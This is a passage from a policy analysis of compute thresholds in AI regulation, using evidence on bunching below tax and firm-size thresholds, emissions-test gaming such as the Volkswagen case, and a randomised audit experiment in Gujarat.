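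For AI, the equivalent of the tax formula would put the threshold at the amount of compute where the expected harm that the duties prevent equals the cost of administering and complying with them. A regulator could learn the costs from the companies' accounts. If they were $10 million per model, the duties would be worth imposing when they reduced the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by at least one percentage point. Nobody knows whether SB 53 does that for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, or how much less it would reduce the risk at 10^25. A regulator can't use the formula to set the threshold without knowing these things, especially the second.

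### Where to put the cutoff on a noisy test

Raising the cutoff on a noisy test exempts more of the dangerous models from safeguards, and lowering it restricts more of the harmless ones. The standard solution from decision theory is to set the cutoff so that, for a model that scores exactly there, the expected harm from missing a danger equals the expected harm from a false alarm.

Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous before anyone tests it, *M* the cost of a missed danger, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *r* how many times likelier a certain score is for a dangerous model than for a harmless one. The developer should apply safeguards when

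*p* × *r* × *M* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *F*

Take the 40-task test from the earlier example, and assume that dangerous models would pass 55% of all such tasks and harmless ones 45%. A score of 20 is then equally likely from either, so *r* = 1, and each further pass multiplies *r* by (0.55 ÷ 0.45)², or about 1.5. These are the lowest scores that should trigger safeguards:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | A missed danger costs 10 times a false alarm | A missed danger costs 1,000 times a false alarm |
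|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| 10% | 20 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

A 50% pass rate is therefore the right cutoff in one of the four cases. With a cutoff of 9, about 99.9% of harmless models would trigger the safeguards, so the developer might as well skip the test and apply the safeguards to every model. With 400 tasks and the same costs, the cutoff would be 189, or 47%, and only about a fifth of harmless models would reach it.

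Of the four inputs, companies know *F* best, since they can estimate what safeguards and delays cost them. They can only guess at *p*. Estimating *r* properly would take test scores from many models known to be dangerous, and no such collection exists for bioweapons. *M* depends on how many people would die and how one values their lives. Any cutoff a developer picks, even a round number, implies answers to these questions. If the chance of danger is 10%, a cutoff of 20 only makes sense for someone who thinks a missed danger is between about 9 and 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

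### Who stays below the line

A developer has a preferred amount of training compute, and the law imposes a burden worth *K* dollars on any model above the threshold. Because compute varies so widely, distance from the threshold is easiest to measure in tenfold steps. A model planned at ten times the threshold is one step above it, and one planned at twice the threshold is about 0.3 steps above it.

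Suppose that moving *d* steps from the preferred size costs the developer (*a*/2)*d*², where *a* measures how much it suffers from training a model of the wrong size. The square means that small changes cost very little, which is reasonable close to the developer's best choice, and that large ones get expensive quickly. The developer stays below the line if

(*a*/2)*d*² < *K*, which is the same as *d* < √(2*K*/*a*)

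The following figures are invented. If *K* is $5 million and *a* is $1 billion, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1 steps. Since 10^0.1 is about 1.26, developers that planned models at up to 1.26 times the line shrink them to stay below it. Company A, which wanted 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, would save $5 million and lose less than $1 million by training a slightly smaller model. A developer that wanted 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would lose about $15.5 million by shrinking its model to fit, so it crosses the line and accepts the duties.

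If the burden quadruples to $20 million, the limit only doubles, to 0.2 steps or 1.58 times the line. The developer that wanted 1.5 × 10^26 now shrinks its model too. For a developer to give up a full tenfold step, *K* would have to be $500 million. Disclosure duties are unlikely to cost that much, but a power to block a release easily could.

A reporting response, such as leaving part of the run out of the total, may be cheaper than shrinking the model. If its *a* is $40 million, including the risk of a penalty, the limit for a $5 million burden is 0.5 steps, and a model at 3.2 times the line can be reported as below it. A developer that can combine the two methods would cover about 96% of the distance through reporting and 4% by training less. Slemrod has proposed a similar ordering for taxes, in which people change the timing of a transaction most readily, then their accounting, and last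 how much they work or save.

When a line depends on a product's features instead of its size, companies may design new products to fall on the side they prefer. Slemrod mentions that Indonesia's favourable tax treatment of motorcycles led to a motorcycle with three wheels and benches for up to eight passengers.

### What this would look like in data

Suppose that without any rule, developers would train ten models in each band of a tenth of a step. The invented figures above then predict this:

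| Training compute (× 10^26 FLOP) | Models with no rule | Models if *K* = $5 million | Models if *K* = $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 to 0.79 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.79 to 1.00 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1.00 to 1.26 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.26 to 1.58 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.58 to 2.00 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Excess mass appears just below the threshold and a gap appears just above it, and both grow with the burden of crossing it. The gap distinguishes a notch from a kink, which produces bunching without a gap. Economists have measured both patterns around tax thresholds.

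Making the number easier to adjust has the same effect as raising the burden. If *K* stays at $5 million but *a* falls from $1 billion to $250 million, the last column is the same. We can estimate only the ratio of *K* to *a* from the data. A large bunch could therefore mean that a law is very burdensome or that its number is easy to manipulate, and a lawmaker would want to respond quite differently to each.

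In practice, the gap above a threshold is rarely empty. In the earlier income tax example, people who still earn between $50,000 and $56,250 presumably can't adjust their income or haven't noticed the notch. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) uses these people to correct the estimate. If 40% of the workers one would expect in that range are still there, the bunch reflects only the other 60%, and the full response would be about 1.7 times as large. This correction is harder to make for compute, because a larger model has extra value to its developer and outsiders don't know how much.

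The bunch may also be spread out. Anagol, Davids and colleagues' *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* assumes that people can choose from only a few scattered incomes, which explains why many end up somewhat below a cutoff and some stay above it. AI developers probably face a similar constraint because they rent chips in large blocks, so one that wants to stay below 10^26 might end up at 0.85 × 10^26.

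Even a strong response would be hard to detect with so few models. If researchers expected three models in the gap and found none, the probability of that happening by chance would be 5%, but if they expected only one, it would be 37%. They would also need accurate estimates of training compute. With a $5 million burden, the gap ends at 1.26 times the line, so an outside estimate that is off by a factor of two would put a model on the wrong side of the gap.

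## Tax and firm-size data on staying just below a threshold

Tax authorities hold records on millions of people and firms, which show in detail who stays just below a cutoff. Economists have found bunching below thresholds in income tax, labour law, tax inspection and bank regulation. It is harder to tell whether these people and firms really earned or produced less, or only declared less.

### How to measure a bunch

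Suppose that anyone who earns more than $50,000 a year owes a flat fee of $2,000. Nobody who understands this notch and can control their income should then earn between $50,000 and $52,000. Economists would start by sorting everyone into bands of income and counting them:

| Income | People counted | People expected without the fee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44,000–46,000 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
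| $46,000–48,000 | 105 | 105 | 0 |
| $48,000–50,000 | 220 | 100 | +120 |
| $50,000–52,000 | 19 | 95 | −76 |
| $52,000–54,000 | 56 | 90 | −34 |
| $54,000–56,000 | 75 | 85 | −10 |
| $56,000–58,000 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| $58,000–60,000 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

The third column can't be observed, so economists estimate it by fitting a curve to the bands away from the cutoff and extending it across the middle. Here the outer counts fall by five per band, so a straight line is enough. Real data usually need a curve with several bends.

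They also have to decide which bands to leave out of the fit. The bunch is usually sharp, so they can pick the lower edge of the excluded range by eye. They find the upper edge by starting just above the cutoff and moving up, refitting the curve each time, until the number of people missing above the cutoff equals the excess below it. In this example, that happens at $56,000.

The last step converts the excess into a response:

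*B* ≈ *h* × (1 − *a*) × Δ*z*

*B* is the excess, 120 people. *h* is the number of people the curve predicts per dollar of income near the cutoff, about 100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05. *a* is the share of people who stay in the income range where they are plainly worse off, 19 out of 95, or 20%. Δ*z* is the average income that people who respond are willing to give up, 120 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = $3,000. The gap closes at $56,000, so the most responsive people gave up about $6,000.

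People who only roughly know their income tend to report round numbers, so some of the 120 might have declared $50,000 even if there were no fee. Economists can estimate how many from the pile-ups at similar round numbers that have no tax consequence.

### Pakistan's income tax

Pakistan used to tax personal income with a series of notches. For the self-employed, the tax rate rose from 0 to 25% in thirteen steps, and each new rate applied to the person's whole income. Wage earners had a separate, gentler schedule of twenty steps. At an income of 500,000 rupees (roughly $6,000 to $8,000 at the time), earning one more rupee raised a self-employed person's tax by 12,500 rupees and a wage earner's by 5,000.

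Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied these steps in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, also a chapter of Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*. They had every personal tax return filed in Pakistan for 2006 to 2009, about four million in all. Filers were an unusual group, since more than 99% were men and most Pakistanis earned too little to owe income tax or worked in agriculture, which was exempt.

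Bunches appeared below every notch they examined. At the notches from 300,000 to 600,000 rupees, the excess among the self-employed was 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the expected distribution. Among wage earners it was only 0.3 to 0.8 times. These figures leave out people who declared income in even thousands, to avoid confusing tax avoidance with rounding. The table compares the two groups at two of the cutoffs they shared:

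| Group and cutoff (rupees) | Rise in tax rate | Range above the cutoff where people are plainly worse off | Share who stayed there | Income given up by those who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, 400,000 | 2.5 points | 11,111 | 71% | 29,500 |
| Self-employed, 500,000 | 2.5 points | 14,286 | 51% | 30,500 |
| Wage earners, 400,000 | 1 point | 4,145 | 91% | 9,000 |
| Wage earners, 500,000 | 1 point | 5,236 | 89% | 11,000 |

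Wage earners faced smaller jumps in tax, but they also had less control over their income. Many work fixed hours for fixed pay, and their employers report that pay to the tax authority. A self-employed person can put off a job or leave it off a tax return, and audits in Pakistan were rare and ineffective.

The fourth column shows that around 90% of the wage earners expected just above a cutoff stayed there, although they could have taken home more money by earning less. Kleven and Waseem calculate that if people had faced no obstacles to adjusting their incomes, bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed.

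Some of these people had misunderstood the tax. Between 15% and 30% of the self-employed in the worse-off ranges calculated a tax that didn't match the income they declared, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below a cutoff. They also tended to learn. Among the self-employed who filed every year, 3.6% were in a worse-off range in 2009, but only 0.1% were in one in all four years. Over the same period, the share just below a cutoff rose from 25% to 32%. So a regulator who sees little bunching soon after introducing a threshold can't assume that bunching will stay low.

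The bunches were large because the effective tax on extra income just above a notch was over 100%. The taxpayers were not especially sensitive to tax. Most of the self-employed would earn only about 0.5% to 1.5% more if the share they kept of an extra rupee went up by 10%.

In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an earlier version of the paper, Kleven and Waseem (2012) compared the income that wage earners declared with the pay that their employers reported. They concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in work. They had no second record of income for the self-employed.

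Pakistan also charged people higher tax rates on all their income if at least half of it came from self-employment. For people with both wages and self-employment income, crossing that threshold raised the tax rate by an average of six percentage points. Many of them reported a self-employment share just under half. The most responsive seem to have lowered their share from as much as 87%, but the data can't show whether they changed their work or relabelled their earnings.

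### France's 50-employee line

French firms with 50 or more employees have to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In the tax records, many more firms have 49 employees than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used this pattern to estimate what the duties cost.

The bunch at 49 employees is weak evidence about firms well above the threshold, so they also used the overall distribution of firm sizes. The number of firms normally falls with size according to a power law, which forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France, the line drops at 50 employees and then continues with the same slope, as if every larger firm had shrunk a little. From the size of this drop, they calculated that the duties work like a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the cost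 at 3.4% of GDP with French wages, which can't easily fall, and at 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

This assumes that firms count their employees honestly, which Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) checked in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. A firm's tax return gives the average of its headcounts at the end of each quarter. Employers must also report every employee's pay, hours and dates of employment to the social security system, mainly so that the state can calculate benefits and pensions. The spike at 49 disappeared when Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu used these payroll records to recalculate each firm's headcount under the tax return's definition.

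Honest mistakes were common, since only 10% to 20% of firms declared exactly the recalculated number of employees. But the share that declared too few rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. The share that left out exactly one employee jumped among firms that really had 50, the share that left out exactly two jumped among firms that had 51, and the pattern continued for firms more than 20 employees over the line. Each of these omissions brought the declared total to 49, which random errors wouldn't do so consistently.

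Firms also risked little by reporting a false headcount. The tax authority generally doesn't use the figure to calculate tax, so it has little reason to check it or fine anyone for getting it wrong. The labour code has its own definition, based on full-time equivalents, but workers and unions can't get the contract details they would need to apply it. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that the tax-return figure is usually the only public one, so a union looking for firms that should have a works council has to rely on it.

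Firms could therefore avoid a duty by misreporting a number that didn't legally determine whether the duty applied. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared headcount reached 50, but not when the recalculated number of full-time equivalents did. Even among firms with around 70 full-time equivalents, more than half had not reported a works council election to the government.

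Garicano and colleagues had already tested their results on payroll data, where they admit the jump at 50 is less clear. They got similar cost estimates, because those depend mostly on the lasting drop in the number of firms above 50. Askenazy and colleagues find neither the spike nor the drop in their own recalculated figures, and their comparisons of firms on either side of 50 suggest that the threshold has only limited effects on growth. The two groups disagree about what the payroll records show, so the overall cost remains uncertain. But the spike at 49 seems to come mostly from how firms report their size, and an estimate that assumes full compliance is hard to trust when so many firms above the threshold don't comply.

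### Spain's inspection line and American banks

Spanish firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue face more tax inspection, but they pay the same tax rates and file the same forms as firms below the threshold. Since 1995, a special unit of the tax authority has monitored these larger firms. It has more auditors per firm than the rest of the authority, and they are better qualified.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, used data on 285,570 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million and found a clear cluster of them just below the €6 million threshold. On average, firms in the affected range declared €94,000 less than they otherwise would have, about 1.6% of revenue. The firms that responded to the threshold declared between €276,000 and €520,000 less.

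A firm that really holds back its output to stay under €6 million would tend to be efficient for its size, so it would spend less on labour and materials per euro of sales than other firms. If firms were doing this, both kinds of spending should be higher, as a share of revenue, just above the line. Wages did rise, but spending on materials fell sharply. This makes sense if firms below the line exaggerated their purchases and hid some of their wages, both of which reduce tax. At least part of the response was therefore false reporting rather than lower output.

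The bunch of firms just below the threshold was larger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among restaurants and shops. Extra auditors are more effective when every sale also appears in another firm's books, so a wholesaler with something to hide has more reason to avoid them, even though a restaurant can hide cash more easily.

Spain never updated its threshold. The number of firms above it rose from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007, mainly because of inflation and economic growth, while the unit's staff stayed about the same size. An AI regulator with a fixed compute threshold could also see its workload outgrow its staff.

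American banks give better evidence of a real response. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators assess how well a bank serves its local communities. A 1995 reform gave banks with less than $250 million in assets a simpler assessment. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) reports that for banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in 1994, annual asset growth fell by 4.4 percentage points after the reform. The effect appeared in 1995, with no sign of it in earlier years. The estimate comes from comparing growth before and after the reform, so it doesn't depend on a fitted curve. Some banks may still have kept lending as before and sold the loans to stay small.

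Bunching can also reveal how much a rule costs firms. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 added requirements at certain asset levels, such as annual stress tests above $10 billion. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) estimated the cost of these rules from how far banks went to stay below the thresholds. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the cost was 0.52% of annual profits, or $4.16 million a year, enough to employ 52 more compliance officers. This is substantial, but much less than most surveys of banks had suggested. Legislators should probably expect AI companies to exaggerate the cost of a compute threshold somewhat, too.

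### Removing the jump

A government that wants to discourage bunching can turn the notch into a kink, so that the higher rate applies only to the amount above the threshold. The United Kingdom did this in December 2014 for stamp duty, a tax on buying property. Before then, the buyer of a £250,000 home paid 1%, or £2,500, while the buyer of a £250,001 home paid 3% of the whole price, or £7,500. Buyers and sellers therefore had a reason to settle on £250,000, and Michael Best and Henrik Kleven found that sales bunched just below the old thresholds.

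After the reform, each rate applied only to the part of the price within its band. A £250,000 home still cost £2,500 in stamp duty, but the next pound added only five pence. Buyers of more expensive homes could still save some tax by bargaining the price down, but they now had little reason to stop at exactly £250,000.

Pakistan tried something similar in 2008, when it let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule and a new one with kinks. For anyone who picked the cheaper option, the reform in effect removed the notches. Kleven and Waseem found that both the bunches and the gaps above them disappeared. The new kinks sometimes produced small bunches at other incomes, but none was large enough to rule out chance.

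This also helps confirm that the notches caused the bunching, since the wage earners and their jobs didn't change overnight. However, the remedy works only for burdens that a government can divide, such as a tax charged separately on each pound of a house price. It doesn't work for a requirement to set up a works council, which a firm can't partly meet.

### The dispute over what bunching can measure

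Sören Blomquist, Whitney Newey and colleagues raised a basic objection to the method, mainly as it applies to kinks. The number of people in a bunch depends both on how far people are willing to move and on how many would otherwise have earned a little more, but researchers can observe only the total. In the worked example, the 120 extra people could have come from a range $3,000 wide with 40 people per $1,000 able to respond, or from a range $1,500 wide with 80 per $1,000. People would be twice as responsive in the first case as in the second.

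Economists choose between such cases by assuming that the missing part of the distribution continues the visible part smoothly. Blomquist and his colleagues showed that without such an assumption, the same bunching at a kink is compatible with any positive degree of responsiveness. Economists can't check the assumption against the incomes above a kink, because the tax has shifted those too.

Waseem's chapter on Pakistani companies shows how much the estimated excess depends on how the curve is fitted. The companies paid 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover in tax, whichever was higher, so there was a kink where profits were 1.43% of turnover. The excess of companies there was 4.44 times the height of the fitted curve. Curves with fewer or more bends gave estimates from 3.92 to 6.05. Changing how many bands were left out of the fit affected the result even more, and the lowest estimate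 was 1.83.

But these companies were almost certainly responding to the tax. The government suspended the turnover tax for 2008, and the excess fell to 0.02. It brought the tax back at 0.5% in 2009 and raised it to 1% in 2010. The increase moved the kink to 2.86%, and the bunching moved with it. Firms that paid a lower profit tax had a kink at 2.5% and bunched there.

Comparisons like these are the best reply to the objection. If the threshold moves, or if similar firms face a different one, economists can observe the distribution without the threshold instead of guessing it. Blomquist and his colleagues accept that variation between tax schedules can identify the response if people's preferences have a certain mathematical form. They also showed that milder assumptions about the shape of the distribution can narrow the range of answers. Marinho Bertanha, Andrew McCallum and Nathan Seegert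 have since developed methods for checking how much an estimate depends on such assumptions. When they applied these methods to self-employed Americans, the estimates were robust to different assumptions for unmarried people but not for married couples.

Estimates from notches are less vulnerable than estimates from kinks, because economists can measure the gap above a notch as well as the bunching below it. Kleven and Waseem argue that their method therefore needs weaker assumptions than methods for kinks. It still relies on a fitted curve and assumes that the share of people who don't respond is about the same throughout the affected range.

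People may also misread the rule. Gelber and Jones found signs that some Americans treat a kink in their Social Security benefits as if it were a notch. They react more strongly than the real rule justifies, so an economist who assumes they understand it will overestimate how sensitive they are to taxes in general.

### Applying this to a few dozen models

With so few models, a cluster just below a compute threshold would be about as hard to detect as the gap above it. Suppose that 30 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. The band just below California's threshold, from 0.79 to 1.00 × 10^26, would then contain 1.5 models on average, and four or more would fall there by chance about 7% of the time. Even if SB 53 persuaded two or three developers to shrink their models, nobody could distinguish the result from chance. A response of 1.6%, the average in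 Spain, would also be smaller than the error in outside estimates of compute.

Fitting a curve to model sizes would be especially dubious, because there is no reason to expect a smooth distribution when a few companies choose the sizes, often with the same chips and similar budgets. A cluster at 0.9 × 10^26 might only mean that several companies had bought data centres of the same size.

Researchers also can't apply the rate of bunching in tax data directly to AI. Many Pakistani taxpayers missed an easy saving because they didn't understand the tax schedule, whereas a company that spends $100 million on a training run has lawyers who understand the rules. Its difficulties in staying below a threshold are more likely to be technical or commercial, such as losing customers to a rival with a larger model. The Spanish firms are a closer comparison, but the typical one had fewer resources than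 a leading AI developer and much more to gain from hiding revenue.

The French study is more useful because its method would also work for a single company. Economists discovered the false headcounts by comparing them with payroll records that employers kept for another purpose and had good reason to get right. The equivalents for a training run are cloud bills, chip logs and electricity use. If a developer declares 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP but its chips ran long enough to perform twice that, a regulator could question the figure without data from other developers. The developer could still dispute which computing belonged to the run, but would have much less room to dispute how much computing took place.

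Documents may be the best evidence of real responses, since a company that designs a product to stay under a limit, as chip makers have done with export rules, usually leaves some record of the decision. A change in the threshold would also provide evidence. If Congress adopted 10^25 and developers that used to stop just short of 10^26 began to stop just short of the new threshold, even a handful of cases would be hard to attribute to chance.

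## Emissions tests compared with the road, and an audit experiment

Anyone with the right instruments can check a car's official emissions by measuring its exhaust on the road. Researchers can use this independent second measurement, which tax economists usually lack, to tell whether a carmaker has reduced pollution or only the test result.

### Tuning and cheating

In a laboratory emissions test, a driver takes the car through a fixed sequence of speeds and accelerations on a chassis dynamometer, a treadmill for cars. Instruments measure the tailpipe gases, and the car passes if its emissions are within the legal limit. The US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and contribute to smog, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre for the diesel cars at the centre of the Volkswagen scandal.

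A fixed cycle makes cars comparable, but engineers also know exactly what the car will have to do. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how European carmakers took advantage of this. They removed optional equipment to make the test car lighter, took off the side mirrors, taped over seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. The rules didn't expressly forbid modified test cars. Carmakers also paid the outside companies that ran the tests, so those companies had little reason to be strict.

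This is tuning for the test. It becomes cheating when the carmaker breaks a rule, such as the American ban on "defeat devices", which bypass or disable a required part of a car's emission controls. An engine that happens to run most efficiently at the test's speeds is a borderline case, but software that detects a test and turns the controls down afterwards is clearly cheating. Taping the seams and installing a defeat device are both reporting responses, since they lower the measured emissions without making the car cleaner on the road. The legal difference between them doesn't show which does more damage.

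### Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid a team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to measure what diesel cars sold in America emitted in normal driving (West Virginia University slides, 2019). The team tested three cars, two of them Volkswagens, with portable equipment on five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and a mountain road (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). California's air regulator also tested the two Volkswagens in its laboratory.

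| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not part of the laboratory comparison |

The BMW met the limit in most kinds of driving, so a diesel car could do it. Cold engines pollute more, but that couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results, because the team took its road measurements with warm engines. The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but were within the limit on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed.

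None of this proved that Volkswagen had cheated, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. In September 2015, 16 months after their report, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. Some of these had larger engines and emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims, on top of a multi-billion-dollar settlement it had already agreed to.

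The EPA's ordinary checks had missed the software for years. The agency tested only a few dozen cars in use each year, and the tests that manufacturers had to run on customers' cars had not revealed a problem either. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices.

Europe was already working on road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, and most of the groups that supplied the European data were helping to prepare the EU's new road test. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass this test as well as the laboratory one. Tuning a car for a road test is harder because traffic, weather and hills vary, but that variation also makes the results less consistent. On the Passat's long trip, the standard deviation was 0.21 grams per kilometre, almost as large as the average of 0.26. The EU therefore allowed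 a margin, and at first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road and still pass. Regulators had to bargain over this margin, which was partly a concession to carmakers.

### The gap in carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide is easier to check, because it depends on how much fuel a car burns. In Europe, the limit applies to the average official emissions of all the new cars a manufacturer sells in a year. For more than a decade, ICCT researchers have compared the official figures with fuel records, including some from a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. They define the gap as the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official value.

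The latest report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), puts the gap at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. In 2017 the EU began replacing the old test with one meant to resemble normal driving more closely. ICCT's earlier studies found a gap of only about 8% under the new test in 2018, but it then started to grow again.

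The EU has also required fuel meters in new cars since 2021, so regulators no longer have to rely on volunteers. Data from about 8 million cars, excluding plug-in hybrids, show a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The website data show a gap of only 11% to 12% for the same years, so its size is uncertain, but it is rising in both sources. Some gap would exist even if nobody gamed the test, because people drive fast, carry luggage and use air conditioning. Those factors are a weaker explanation for why the gap keeps growing.

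The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge. Those registered in 2023 emitted on average about five times their official value, mainly because the official formula overestimates how much of their driving is electric. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre when running on its engine alone. If the formula assumes that 85% of driving is electric, the car's official value is 22.5 grams per kilometre. If only 25% is electric, the car emits 112.5 grams, five times as much. A manufacturer can therefore lower its official emissions by selling more plug-in hybrids, without modifying the test car.

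The EU plans to make the formula more realistic in 2027. The campaign group T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that carmakers are lobbying against such corrections. It also reports that the cars' average emissions on the road reached six times the official figure in the data for 2024.

The gap between official and road emissions makes the policy much less effective. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by 15%. Excluding electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% and road emissions by 1%. They recommend tightening a manufacturer's future targets if its gap grows, so that it would gain little from improving only its test results.

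### Who gained from the gaming

Reynaert and Sallee used the timing of European policy to check whether regulation had caused the gap. The laboratory rating had appeared on consumer labels for about a decade before the EU announced binding carbon dioxide standards in 2007. No carmaker met the new standards at the time, and without changes, carmakers would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also started to tax cars according to their ratings.

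The economists had fuel-card records for more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands from 2004 to 2015. The gap was small and fairly stable for cars made before 2007, then rose to more than 50% for 2014 models. They concluded that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy was false. Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. But that was also true before 2007, so it doesn't explain the increase.

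Reynaert and Sallee argue that car buyers probably gained from the gaming, even though they relied on false ratings. Meeting the standard honestly would have forced carmakers to raise prices or sell cars that people liked less. If honest compliance adds €1,000 to the price of a car and gaming adds only €100, for example, the buyer pays €900 less under gaming. A buyer who believes the false rating may pick the wrong car, but she usually loses little by this, because a buyer with a strong preference for another car would have chosen it anyway. In their simulations, the benefit from lower prices was typically about ten times the loss from mistaken choices.

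The result holds only when there is a regulation to evade. Without one, gaming makes cars look better than they are, so sellers can charge more and buyers lose. The result also leaves out the harm to everyone else. Reynaert and Sallee valued the missing emission reductions at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014. If AI companies gamed a safety test, their customers might similarly get cheaper or earlier models while other people bore most of the risk, so a regulator shouldn't count on customers to complain.

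### Heavier cars in Japan

A rule can also backfire when firms obey it honestly. Japan's fuel-economy targets for cars drop in steps as weight increases. Suppose cars under 1,500 kilograms must travel 14 kilometres per litre and all others only 12. A car that weighs 1,480 kilograms and travels 13 kilometres per litre misses its target. Adding 20 kilograms would let it beat the lower target, even though it would burn slightly more fuel.

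Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013 and found clusters at the weights where the fuel-economy target dropped. They estimate that carmakers made about 10% of models heavier because of the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars are more dangerous to people outside them, and they roughly estimate that this added danger alone cost society $1 billion a year. The added weight was a real change to the cars, unlike the taped seams, but it worked against the aim of saving fuel.

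Japan had a reason to consider weight, since a single target for all cars would have cost makers of large cars far more. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets did better than a single target. A single target with tradable credits did better still, since companies that could improve cheaply could sell credits to the others.

President Biden's executive order on AI had a similar weakness, because its lower compute threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A developer could have avoided that threshold by adding enough ordinary text to make biological data a minority of the training data, without making the model any less able to design a pathogen.

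### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private environmental auditors. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards are strict on paper. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports.

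Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and barely looked at them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these private audits. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system, which changed four things:

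- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

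The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of these plants. The following results are for particulate matter, an air pollutant with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre:

| Audit system | Auditors' readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Rechecks in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
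| Random assignment and central payment | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the rechecks showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The false readings tended to be just under the limit, perhaps because a very clean result from a dirty plant would look suspicious.

The rechecks ruled out the possibility that plants were honestly cleaning up just enough to comply, because the true readings didn't cluster below the limit. The audit reports alone couldn't have ruled this out. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, which might explain some of the difference. But it would be hard for so many plants to land just below the limit that way, and plants in both groups knew the dates.

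The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution where the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus separately, so the experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed.

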